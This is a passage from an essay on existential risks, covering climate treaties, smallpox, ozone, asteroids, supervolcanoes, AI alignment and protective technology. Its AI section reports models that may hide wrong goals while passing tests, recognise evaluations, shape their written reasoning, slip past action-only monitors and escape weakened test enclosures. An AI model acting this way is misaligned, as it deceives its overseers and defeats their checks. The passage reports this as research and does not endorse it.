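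Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 made little difference. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the average chance of success to 61%, but with only ten groups in each version, the increase could have been luck. With the narrower range, complete safety would have cost each player $22 instead of the $20 that most aimed for, and only a fifth of those groups paid it.

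A larger experiment exposes a weakness in the theory, because some groups failed even when they knew the threshold and cooperation was in each player's interest. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people to play in groups of five. All 25 groups succeeded when a known threshold required half of their money, but only 64% did when it required three-quarters. When the higher threshold was uncertain, 28% of groups gave the average amount needed. Warnings that the threshold was higher than the players had first thought didn't reliably raise that share.

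Barrett (2013) had reached a similar conclusion in theory, finding that treaties easily coordinate countries around a known threshold when the benefits are high relative to the costs, but typically fail when the net benefits are lower.

Other experiments differ on how much harm uncertainty does. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and groups did especially badly when they didn't even know the odds. But *All It Takes Is One* (2021) found that an uncertain threshold didn't reduce contributions when success depended on the total. It did the most damage in weakest-link games, where nobody can make up for a player who gives too little. So the collapse that Barrett and Dannenberg saw doesn't happen in every game, and its size depends on the details.

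All these games also leave out conflicts of interest within a country, because each player is one person who both pays the cost and gets the benefit. In a real country, a coal company may bear much of the cost of a policy while the benefit goes to farmers or to people not yet born. The games can show how countries would behave if each had a single interest, but many of the difficulties emphasised in the argument from motives arise inside countries.

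### Smallpox

When the eradication campaign began, smallpox was killing over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. *Resources* explains that rich countries also had something to gain, because the vaccine was costly and sometimes dangerous, and they could stop using it only once smallpox had been eliminated in every country.

Suppose eliminating smallpox would cost a country $10 million, and being able to stop vaccinating would be worth $30 million to it. If every other country eliminates the disease, this country gains $20 million by doing so too, not counting the lives saved at home. If even one other country fails, this country has spent $10 million and must keep vaccinating. No country can save money by being the last one with smallpox, so countries have almost no temptation to free-ride, whereas with climate change the temptation is strong.

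Countries still had to act at the same time. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on the lessons for malaria, describes the fear of "ping-pong smallpox", in which neighbours keep reinfecting one another. In 1960 a conference organised by the World Health Organization (WHO) urged countries with smallpox to synchronise their campaigns, but Brazil and many African countries declined to start. Things changed in 1967, when the WHO obtained dedicated funds, and even small sums helped it encourage countries to expand their programmes.

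Superpower rivalry eventually helped the campaign to eradicate smallpox, because the United States and the Soviet Union could keep competing through work that also saved lives. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication* recounts that the Cold War prevented the two countries from working together in the early years but later became a major driver of the campaign. According to *Rethinking malaria*, the Soviet Union was returning to the global scene and saw an opportunity to win influence, while President Johnson wanted to lead efforts through the United Nations.

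Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* puts the cost of the smallpox eradication campaign at $98 million for donors and $200 million for the countries that had the disease. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, calculates that the benefits to the world were more than 400 times the costs. Donors were slow to pay because each expected the others to, although theory suggests they should have had no trouble funding something so valuable. Barrett concludes that success was not inevitable.

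Luck also mattered in eradicating smallpox. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977, and health workers had to isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. Somalia had a government that could help them, but after 1991 it no longer did, and Barrett doubts that eradication would have been possible then. A pause in Sudan's civil war may also have been essential, and the WHO had no power to bring one about.

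By CSIS's count, the smallpox campaign is the only one of seven attempts to eradicate a human disease that has succeeded, so the incentives of a weakest-link problem are clearly not enough. Barrett noted in 2006 that countries might have to keep vaccinating against polio for technical reasons even after eliminating it, which would remove much of the reward for finishing. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* uses a model to show that coordination sometimes fails even when the benefits to the world exceed the costs, so eradication generally needs strong international institutions.

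### The Montreal Protocol

Protecting the ozone layer looked much more like limiting climate change. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The damage depends on how much all countries release in total, so each country had a reason to keep using CFCs and let others give them up.

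In 1987, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol to cut the production and use of CFCs. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* reports that every member of the United Nations later ratified it, that rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and that the rest of the world did so by 2010. Poorer countries had more time and, from the early 1990s, a fund to help pay for the change.

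Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's trade restrictions, which limited members' trade in CFCs, and in many products that contained them, with countries that stayed out. Suppose that staying out saves a country $10 million a year, but that each member's refusal to trade costs that country $1 million a year. The country will stay out if the treaty has five members and join if it has more than ten. The restrictions therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, in which each country is better off joining once enough others have.

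As Anomaly explains, the sanctions applied only once a minimum number of countries had signed, so early members were not left to act alone. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the restrictions also prevented factories from moving to a country outside the treaty and selling back to its members. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no such measures. It set limits for only 38 rich countries, and Canada exceeded its limit by over 30% but faced no penalty that would have made it comply.

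The benefits of protecting the ozone layer were also very large. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of over $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had acted alone, it would have gained over $1 trillion. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024) credits the treaty with preventing millions of cases of skin cancer, cataracts and other illnesses.

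The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. A 2022 United Nations scientific assessment projected that it would return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to their current policies.

### Were these the easy cases?

Sceptics reply that we can learn little about harder problems from smallpox and ozone, since nobody powerful had much to lose. No industry depended on smallpox. CFCs did make money, but Anomaly notes that chemical companies could sell fairly cheap and effective substitutes instead. He doubts that treaty design explains the difference between Montreal and Kyoto, because it doesn't explain why governments gave only Montreal strong enforcement. His explanation is that cutting greenhouse gases would have cost far more, harmed poor people most, and threatened energy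 companies with political influence in the United States and Australia.

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that skin cancer was an easy danger to explain and that scientists agreed on its cause. For climate change, by contrast, the British Academy's *The new international politics of decarbonisation and climate preservation* reports that the costs of action fall heavily on fossil fuel producers, who lobby against it or pass the costs on to consumers. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that climate politics is mainly a conflict over who gains and who loses, rather than a problem of free-riding between countries. If they are right, the losers could stop their governments from signing even a self-enforcing treaty.

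Barrett accepts part of this. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, he calls smallpox and ozone "relatively easy" and expects many of the remaining problems to be harder. But he maintains that the ozone problem wasn't easy at first, and that the treaty's designers changed countries' incentives by making it costly to stay out.

Barrett, in *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century*, takes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 as a model. Hunters from several countries were killing seals in the open sea, and a country that stopped alone would only have left more for the others. The treaty banned hunting at sea and shared the catch from the breeding grounds among the members, which gave countries that stopped hunting at sea a reason to accept it. It also had ways to make countries join and comply, and to deter new ones from starting to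 hunt. The treaty is a better answer to the sceptics than smallpox is, because people were making money from the harm.

Barrett and Dannenberg cite oil tankers as another example. The MARPOL treaty set technical standards for tankers, which reduced the oil that ships released into the sea. As more countries adopted the standards, the rest had more reason to follow, since a tanker that doesn't meet them is of little use if many ports refuse it.

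Cheap substitutes and trade measures probably explain different parts of the success with ozone. Judging by the American figures, the United States had good reason to give up CFCs whatever other countries did, so it hardly needed treaty design to persuade it. But a government with less to gain, or one hoping to attract factories from abroad, might well have stayed out of the treaty without the threat of trade restrictions. That threat was believable because the countries making it wanted CFCs gone. Treaty design may therefore work only if a core of powerful countries already wants the result.

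Such a core is harder to assemble for climate change, but not obviously impossible. *Earth stewardship* discusses a proposal by the economist William Nordhaus for a climate club, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that linking trade to a global public good produces, at best, a coordination game. Countries could still settle on the bad outcome, in which few join and the threat has little force, just as everyone giving nothing was stable in the example of the ten countries.

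Treaties of this kind work by threatening a country with a loss greater than its gain from staying out. That is feasible when the gain is a few factories, but much less so when a government believes that its survival depends on a weapon. Years of trade sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear bombs. A terrorist group has no trade to lose and would not sign a treaty. Barrett's approach therefore weakens the argument from motives most where the obstacle is free-riding or a moderate economic interest, and least where someone wants the danger itself.

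## The view that technical difficulty can matter more than motive

Nobody wants an asteroid to hit the Earth or a supervolcano to erupt, and no industry would lose money if someone prevented either. Astronomers have found nearly all the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and NASA has changed the path of a small one, but no volcanologist has a proven way to stop an eruption. Since the motives are similar, the obvious explanation for this difference is that stopping an eruption is technically much harder.

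Some researchers think AI alignment is also so technically difficult that the world would be in danger even if every developer were careful and well-meaning. Others think it is easier to solve than a conflict between nations because it is a technical problem.

### Finding asteroids

An asteroid moves under gravity, so astronomers who have measured its position often enough can calculate where it will be decades from now. *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) describes a plan for a survey called Spaceguard. Its designers expected to find more than 95% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within 30 years, for a total of $300 million. Their timing was about right, since NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 asteroids of that size and an estimated 50 still to find, so about 95% have been found.

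That search has greatly reduced the estimated risk. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe happens about once in 500,000 years, or a 1 in 5,000 chance per century. If astronomers have found 95% of the large asteroids and none of those is on course to hit, only the other 5% still pose a danger, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000. This is close to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins's figure of 1 in 120,000. Without moving any asteroids, the search showed that the danger was smaller than anyone could have known beforehand, and it would have given decades of warning if one had been on course to hit.

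Astronomers have found a much smaller share of the medium-sized asteroids. NASA has counted 11,373 wider than 140 metres and estimates that about 14,000 remain to be found. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* reports that only about 30% of those between 100 and 300 metres have been found. An asteroid of this size could devastate a region but would not threaten humanity's survival.

NASA is building a space telescope called NEO Surveyor to find them. It will detect the heat that asteroids give off, so it can find dark ones, and it can look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned launch date of September 2027 and a survey of at least five years. NASA (2026) reported in October that the telescope's sunshade was close to its final form. Congress first gave NASA the job of tracking these asteroids in 2005. Nobody was campaigning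 against it, so the 22-year wait for the telescope is probably due more to low priority than to opposition.

Comets are a harder problem because those from far beyond the planets may give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro thought that defending against them was probably more than civilisation could afford. They estimated that comets might make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard.

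### Moving one

In September 2022, NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one called Didymos. The crash shortened Dimorphos's 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes, much more than predicted. It also slightly changed the pair's path around the Sun. The 2026 paper *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* puts the change in speed at 11.7 millionths of a metre per second, give or take 1.3. Debris flying off the asteroid roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft itself. According to NASA, the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun changed by 0.15 seconds, and this was the first time a human-made object had measurably altered such a path.

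A rough calculation shows what such a small change could achieve. The Earth takes about seven minutes to travel its own width, so, ignoring gravity, an asteroid heading for the middle of the planet would miss if it arrived three and a half minutes early or late. At 0.15 seconds per orbit of the Sun, a shift that large would take about 1,400 orbits, or 3,000 years. But the push had to move Didymos as well as Dimorphos, and judging by their measured sizes and densities, the pair is nearly 200 times as heavy as Dimorphos alone. The same push to a lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would produce a miss in about 15 years.

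With enough warning, a single spacecraft like DART could therefore protect a city from a small asteroid, but it would do little against one that threatened civilisation. Larger spacecraft, more spacecraft or nuclear weapons might work. Sagan and Ostro describe a series of explosions beside the asteroid, each of up to 20 megatons, with careful measurements after every one. They warn against a single large push because changing the asteroid's speed by more than about a metre per second would break it apart.

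Engineers also need to know how different asteroids respond to a push. Hera, a European spacecraft, reached Dimorphos in November 2026 to find out. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or done neither. ESA's *Newsletter December 2026* (2026) reports a crater as wide as the asteroid, one flattened face and other areas that look untouched. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) adds that Dimorphos is tumbling and that hundreds of boulders now surround the asteroid pair. These surprises are a reason to run more tests, which engineers can do on harmless asteroids.

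### The scare over 2024 YR4

Astronomers discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide, in the last days of 2024. It was far too small to endanger humanity, but it tested the system that would respond to a larger one. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*, a 2026 account of the observations, calls it the most significant impact threat in almost two decades.

On 29 January 2025, the International Asteroid Warning Network put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 at 1.3% (*Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032*, 2025). This was above the 1% threshold for a formal warning, and the United Nations notified all its members. According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Near Earth asteroids*, no asteroid had triggered this process before. A group of 20 space agencies that plans deflection missions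 also received the warning.

The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later, according to NASA (2025). By 24 February it was 0.004%, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). One would expect this rise and sudden fall from better measurements. Suppose the possible paths cover a band 100 times as wide as the Earth, so the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations narrow the band to 33 Earth widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. If the band then narrows again and the Earth falls outside it, the chance drops almost to zero.

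Asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to rule that out too (ESA, *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*). Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, reports that the asteroid can't hit the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

The warning system worked well, and governments shared the information without much trouble. But if the chance of an impact had kept rising, no spacecraft would have been ready to launch. The Washington Times (2026) reports that humanity has no way to deflect a dangerous asteroid, even though DART showed that deflection is possible. Nancy Chabot, who led the DART mission, made the same point in Exame's *15 mil asteroides que podem destruir cidades não são monitorados, diz Nasa* (2026). Engineers would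 still have a lot to do, but much of what is missing is money and a decision to spend it.

### Could someone aim an asteroid at the Earth?

Sagan and Ostro worried that deflection technology might be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push a harmless one towards it. They thought this would be harder, but not ten or a hundred times harder. They calculated that about 60 megatons of explosions could make the asteroid 1991 OA hit Earth in 2070. Once astronomers had catalogued nearly all the large asteroids, it might take only a few years to find a suitable one, divert it and cause a global catastrophe.

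They did not assume that a sane government would do this. Their example was Hitler, who in 1945 ordered the destruction of what the German people would need to survive. They recommended carrying out the survey but waiting to develop deflection technology until astronomers found a threatening asteroid, since there would probably be decades of warning.

The success of the survey makes their comparison more worrying in one way. If the natural risk is now about 1 in 100,000 per century, deliberate misuse would be the larger danger even if it were only slightly more likely than that. A risk that was purely technical at first would then come partly from human motives.

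*Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, argues that this danger is small for now. Hitting a small target with an asteroid is harder than making it miss Earth, and an attacker would also have to stop anyone from pushing it away again. The asteroid would take months or longer to arrive, and the war might be over by then. States with nuclear weapons already have a faster way to attack, and a group that wanted to kill everyone would find biological weapons much cheaper. Even so, according to the analysis, the danger could grow if people settle other parts of the solar system and routinely move asteroids for mining.

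These replies are convincing for the next few decades. DART could not have put Didymos on course for the Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in the analysis, judges that "no other existential risk is as well-handled as that of asteroids and comets".

### Supervolcanoes

A supervolcano is a volcano that can throw out at least a trillion tonnes of material in a single eruption. Rougier and colleagues (2018) estimated in *The global magnitude–frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions* that such eruptions happen about once every 17,000 years, though the true figure could be anywhere from 5,200 to 48,000 years. Eruptions as large as Toba's are rarer. The most recent supereruption was at Taupo in New Zealand, about 25,500 years ago.

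Supereruptions happen once every 17,000 years on average, which means a chance of about 1 in 170 per century. That is some 700 times the chance that an asteroid wider than a kilometre will hit. The two events aren't equally deadly, and humans survived the supereruptions at both Toba and Taupo. But even if only a small fraction of supereruptions threatened civilisation, the danger could easily exceed the remaining danger from asteroids.

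Brian Wilcox, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and his colleagues proposed preventing an eruption at Yellowstone, in the United States, by drilling into the hot rock around the magma and pumping water through it to carry away heat. A power station could use the heat to generate electricity, and selling the electricity might pay for the project. But the magma would take thousands of years to cool, and drilling in the wrong place might set off an eruption.

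*Interventions that may prevent or mollify supervolcanic eruptions* (Denkenberger and Blair, 2018) identifies only five earlier proposals and expands the list to 64. Some would release magma gradually or strengthen the rock above it. The paper looks most closely at delaying an eruption by piling soil or water on the volcano to increase the pressure on the magma. Nobody has shown that any of these methods would work on a real supervolcano.

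It is hard to see how anyone could show that an attempt to prevent a supereruption had worked. Within weeks of DART's impact on the asteroid Dimorphos, astronomers could measure its new orbit and see that the method had worked. The US Geological Survey has put the chance of a supereruption at Yellowstone at about 1 in 730,000 per year. If engineers treated the volcano and no supereruption followed for a century, they would have learned almost nothing about whether the treatment worked, because there would very probably have been none anyway. They could measure changes in temperature or pressure underground, but they would need a reliable theory to connect those changes to the chance of an eruption.

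Monitoring a volcano is more practical than trying to prevent an eruption. At Yellowstone, scientists track earthquakes, gas and the movement of the ground. Cassidy and Mani (2022), in *Huge volcanic eruptions: time to prepare*, report that only 27% of eruptions since 1950 had even one instrument nearby, such as a seismometer. Better monitoring could give people time to evacuate, though a volcano can swell and shake for decades without erupting. Monitoring would not keep the ash and sulphur out of the atmosphere, and people would still need food through the cold years that followed.

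Part of the difficulty may be neglect. Cassidy and Mani point out that governments spend far more on defence against asteroids than on preparing for huge eruptions. In his preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), the astronomer Martin Rees observes that politicians have little incentive to deal with threats that probably won't arrive while they are in office. Neglect explains the missing seismometers, which would be easy to buy. It explains less convincingly why there is no known way to prevent eruptions, though with so little research it would be rash to say that none exists.

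### Why alignment might be beyond goodwill

Classing AI with these technical risks is much more controversial. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost every mental task, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. They think good intentions would not help, because the developers would not know how to carry them out.

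Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make an AI system. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals into a program, and they can't read those numbers well enough to tell what goals the system has ended up with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who passed on their genes. Those ancestors liked sweet food because it supplied energy, but their descendants invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Similarly, an AI system trained to help people might end up with a goal that led to helpful behaviour in training but to something different once it had more options.

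Developers would also struggle to check a system's goals. Suppose a system behaves perfectly in a thousand tests. It may have the right goals, or it may have the wrong ones and understand that behaving badly in a test would lead its developers to change it. The more capable the system, the less developers can learn about its goals from its good behaviour.

Finally, developers may get only one chance, because if a superintelligence has the wrong goals, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Engineers usually improve bridges and aircraft by studying the ones that fail. AI developers would instead have to test their alignment methods on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and then rely on those methods for the first system strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

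Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, agree that poorly specified goals and unreliable evaluation can make an AI system dangerous without any hostility, but they are more cautious about concluding that this would lead to extinction. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene and why no group would survive and recover. Evidence that developers can't control a system's goals supports only one step of that argument.

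In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) give a different reason for pessimism, which is that safety, unlike harm, requires precision. Hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of a dartboard can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board, and hitting the central tenth of the bullseye can be more than ten times harder again. If the possible damage keeps growing as AI becomes more powerful, safety measures have to keep getting closer to perfect, even though they depend on fallible programmers, regulators and off switches.

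The three philosophers conclude that if a serious AI failure is certain, safety measures that postpone it may only ensure that it involves a more powerful system. Similarly, giving chalk to a rock climber who is certain to fall helps her climb higher, so she falls further. They present their surprising conclusion as a puzzle and ask which premise we should reject. The most doubtful one is that failure is certain. Someone could also reply that a small early failure teaches people how to prevent a larger one. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that lessons from weak systems may not apply to a superintelligence.

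### The case that alignment is more tractable

Some people who work on AI safety think alignment is more tractable than other existential risks because it is a single problem with a fairly specific technical description, and one solution might deal with all of it. Nuclear war has no such solution, because avoiding war in one crisis doesn't ensure that it will be avoided in the next.

In Barrett's terms, finding a way to align AI is a best-effort good, because one successful laboratory could share its method with everyone. Getting every developer to use the method would be closer to a weakest-link problem, especially if developers were competing and the method made their systems slower or more expensive.

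But alignment may not have a single solution, even if it can be described as a single problem. A method that works on one generation of AI may fail on the next. Alignment would then be more like computer security, where engineers have to keep finding and fixing new weaknesses. Even those who emphasise the single-problem argument accept that there are other reasons to expect alignment to be less tractable.

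Recent research gives them some encouragement. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents as alignment researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. If AI can do this kind of work, the amount of alignment research could double many times without a matching increase in trained people.

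But the result applies to failures that researchers already know how to measure, and Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about those that developers can't detect. AI is also much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, and none did clearly better than chance.

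Checking what AI systems are doing is also becoming harder. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, and developers read it for signs of deception or other bad behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When told in tests to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

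Results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 show why a good test score is hard to interpret. Help Net Security (November 2026) reports that the model used files or passwords from outside a deliberately weakened enclosure in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But in the UK institute's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The lower rate may mean that its developers made it safer, that it became better at recognising tests, or both.

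The evidence suggests that correcting known failures is fairly tractable, but confirming that no hidden ones remain is much harder. Engineers treating a supervolcano would have a similar problem, since a quiet century wouldn't prove that their treatment had worked. But people can choose not to build a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building one because they do not think more alignment research would be enough. If they are right about the technical difficulty, reducing the risk depends on persuading people to give up something they want.

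## The view that technology can reduce risk without changing motives

People don't have to give up something they want if a safer product provides it. For example, nobody had to persuade households to stop burning whale oil in their lamps, because petroleum products made whale oil unnecessary.

Some researchers hope to reduce existential risks with protective technology, which lowers the chance or the harm of a catastrophe without changing what people want. It can make the safer option cheap enough that selfish people choose it, or make the harm survivable. Greed will keep producing a remedy if the remedy is more profitable, just as, in the argument from motives, it keeps producing a danger after each fix. For example, a power company that cares only about money will build solar farms as long as they are the cheapest option.

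### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that it matters both whether and when people develop a technology, and that funders can influence the timing. The web page *Differential technology development* quotes his principle of paying attention to the relative speed at which different technologies develop. In *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), Sandbrink and colleagues propose delaying or halting technologies that increase risk and advancing those that reduce it, with clean energy as their model. In an earlier version of the paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), they also say that the approach can still help when a harmful technology is already widespread, as coal power is.

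Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes three ways in which one technology can make another less dangerous. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology, as when the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with code locks in the 1960s. Defensive technologies limit the damage without changing the source, as seat belts do for cars. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk. He also imagines a history in which people invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages. Those vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

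Sandberg would rather speed up safer technologies than ban dangerous ones, because bans have a mixed record. Governments agreed in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and few armies seem to want them. But decades of prohibition haven't stopped people from making and taking drugs, and American export controls in the 1990s failed to contain strong encryption. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can make and enforce the decision, but they tend to fail when someone can develop it cheaply in a small laboratory.

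Having many independent actors makes a ban harder to keep, because any one of them can break it. Each extra laboratory that could publish the recipe for a dangerous pathogen adds to the danger. But the same independence makes a protective technology such as a vaccine easier to start, because only one foundation has to pay for it. If ten foundations consider a good project and each has an independent 30% chance of seeing its value and funding it, the chance that at least one does is 97%.

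Sandberg thinks technical fixes work best when they act directly on the cause of the problem, when people can agree on whether they have worked, and when engineers can improve something that already exists. Solar panels meet all three conditions. They replace the burning of fuel, a meter shows how much electricity they produce, and engineers have been improving them for decades. A scheme to prevent supereruptions would fail at least the second condition, because a century without one would be very weak evidence that the scheme had worked.

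### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of this idea d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes speeding up the development of tools that are naturally better for protecting than for destroying. His examples include tests that find new diseases in wastewater, vaccines whose recipes anyone can use, secure software and online fact-checking by ordinary users.

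Buterin wants these tools to keep people safe whether or not "the good guys" are in charge. On this point he differs most from those who would rely on surveillance and stronger central control, which Bostrom thought might be the only general protection. Buterin thinks central authorities are often a source of danger themselves. He points out that governments funded risky virus research that may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the WHO took years to acknowledge that the disease is airborne.

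Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that dies out even though only 60% of people take simple precautions, because filters have already cleaned much of the indoor air. The reasoning is sound, because an outbreak shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would otherwise infect three, precautions have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. If cleaner air has already cut that number to 1.5, they have to prevent only a little more than a third of the remaining infections. A good background defence can therefore make up for many people who won't cooperate.

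Slowing down dangerous technology is a harder problem for him, and he made no specific proposal for it when he first set out the idea. Critics in the AI safety community replied that superintelligence might be only six years away, which would leave too little time to build the defences. He found this the most convincing objection. His first answer is to make the people who use AI systems legally liable, and perhaps also those who build them, offer them as a service or own equipment that an AI takes over.

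If liability weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI hardware that stops working unless three international bodies approve its use every week. His defensive tools need little cooperation from rivals, but governments would have to agree to these controls, and Buterin expects them to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules.

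### Three layers of defence

A protective technology doesn't have to work perfectly if others back it up. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive a global catastrophe and recover. For an engineered virus, the layers might be a laboratory that doesn't leak, health workers who contain the first outbreak and an island that the virus never reaches.

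Extinction requires all three layers to fail. Suppose prevention has a 10% chance of failing this century, response has a 10% chance of failing if prevention does, and resilience has a 10% chance of failing if both do. The chance of extinction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Halving any one of these chances halves the total, to 0.05%.

Cutting a layer's chance of failure by a given proportion therefore cuts the total risk by the same proportion. If prevention has a 40% chance of failing and resilience a 2% chance, taking one percentage point off the first reduces the total risk by a fortieth, while taking one off the second halves it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also point out that some layers are hardly worth strengthening. For example, once a large asteroid has hit, there may be little anyone can do to keep the damage from becoming global, so the money is better spent on finding asteroids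 and securing food.

Some risks that stem from people's motives can be reduced without changing those motives. Preventing a nuclear war requires dealing with governments that want nuclear weapons, but people can store food for survivors without doing so. Even if nobody could make such a war less likely, halving the chance that survivors fail to recover would halve the risk of extinction from the war, though it wouldn't help the people killed in the war itself.

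But one layer's failure often makes the others more likely to fail. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is in a bad state, such as a long war between major powers, and that each layer has a 55% chance of failing in that state and a 5% chance otherwise. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. But the chance that all three fail is now about 1.7%, or 17 times as high as before, and nearly all of it comes from the bad state.

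An improvement that works only in normal times then does very little to reduce the total risk. Halving one layer's chance of failing in normal times, from 5% to 2.5%, would lower the total by less than 1%, while halving the chance of the bad state would roughly halve it. A food reserve that depends on peaceful shipping might therefore be nearly useless when people need it, even if it looks good in a plan.

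Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the term "risk factors" for conditions that weaken the defences without necessarily threatening extinction themselves, such as a regional war that damages international cooperation. An earlier disaster can also weaken the defences. In 1977, a terrorist attack on one airport in the Canary Islands forced planes to divert to another, which became so congested that they had to taxi along the runway. Two of them collided there in the deadliest accident in aviation history. Hatred and rivalry can weaken all three layers at once, so motives matter even when none of the layers is designed to change them.

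### Climate change as a test

Climate change is the best test of whether technology can reduce a risk rooted in motives, because people have spent decades developing substitutes for fossil fuels. Solar power and battery storage both cost about 90% less in the mid-2020s than in 2010, and onshore wind power about 70% less. According to Sandberg, the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time the total number ever shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the price by about 89%.

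According to the latest summary of the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) yearly emissions assessment, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. Fossil fuel use has grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago.

Even so, total emissions haven't clearly begun to fall. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives 2025 emissions as 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, 0.1 billion less than in 2024, which is too small a difference to establish a decline. Fossil fuel emissions rose, but land-use emissions fell enough to offset the increase, partly because wildfires released less than in 2024.

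UNEP also estimates how much warmer the world will be at the end of the century than in pre-industrial times. It is already about 1.4°C warmer.

| Year of UNEP's report | Warming under current policies | Warming if countries carry out their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6 to 2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3 to 2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

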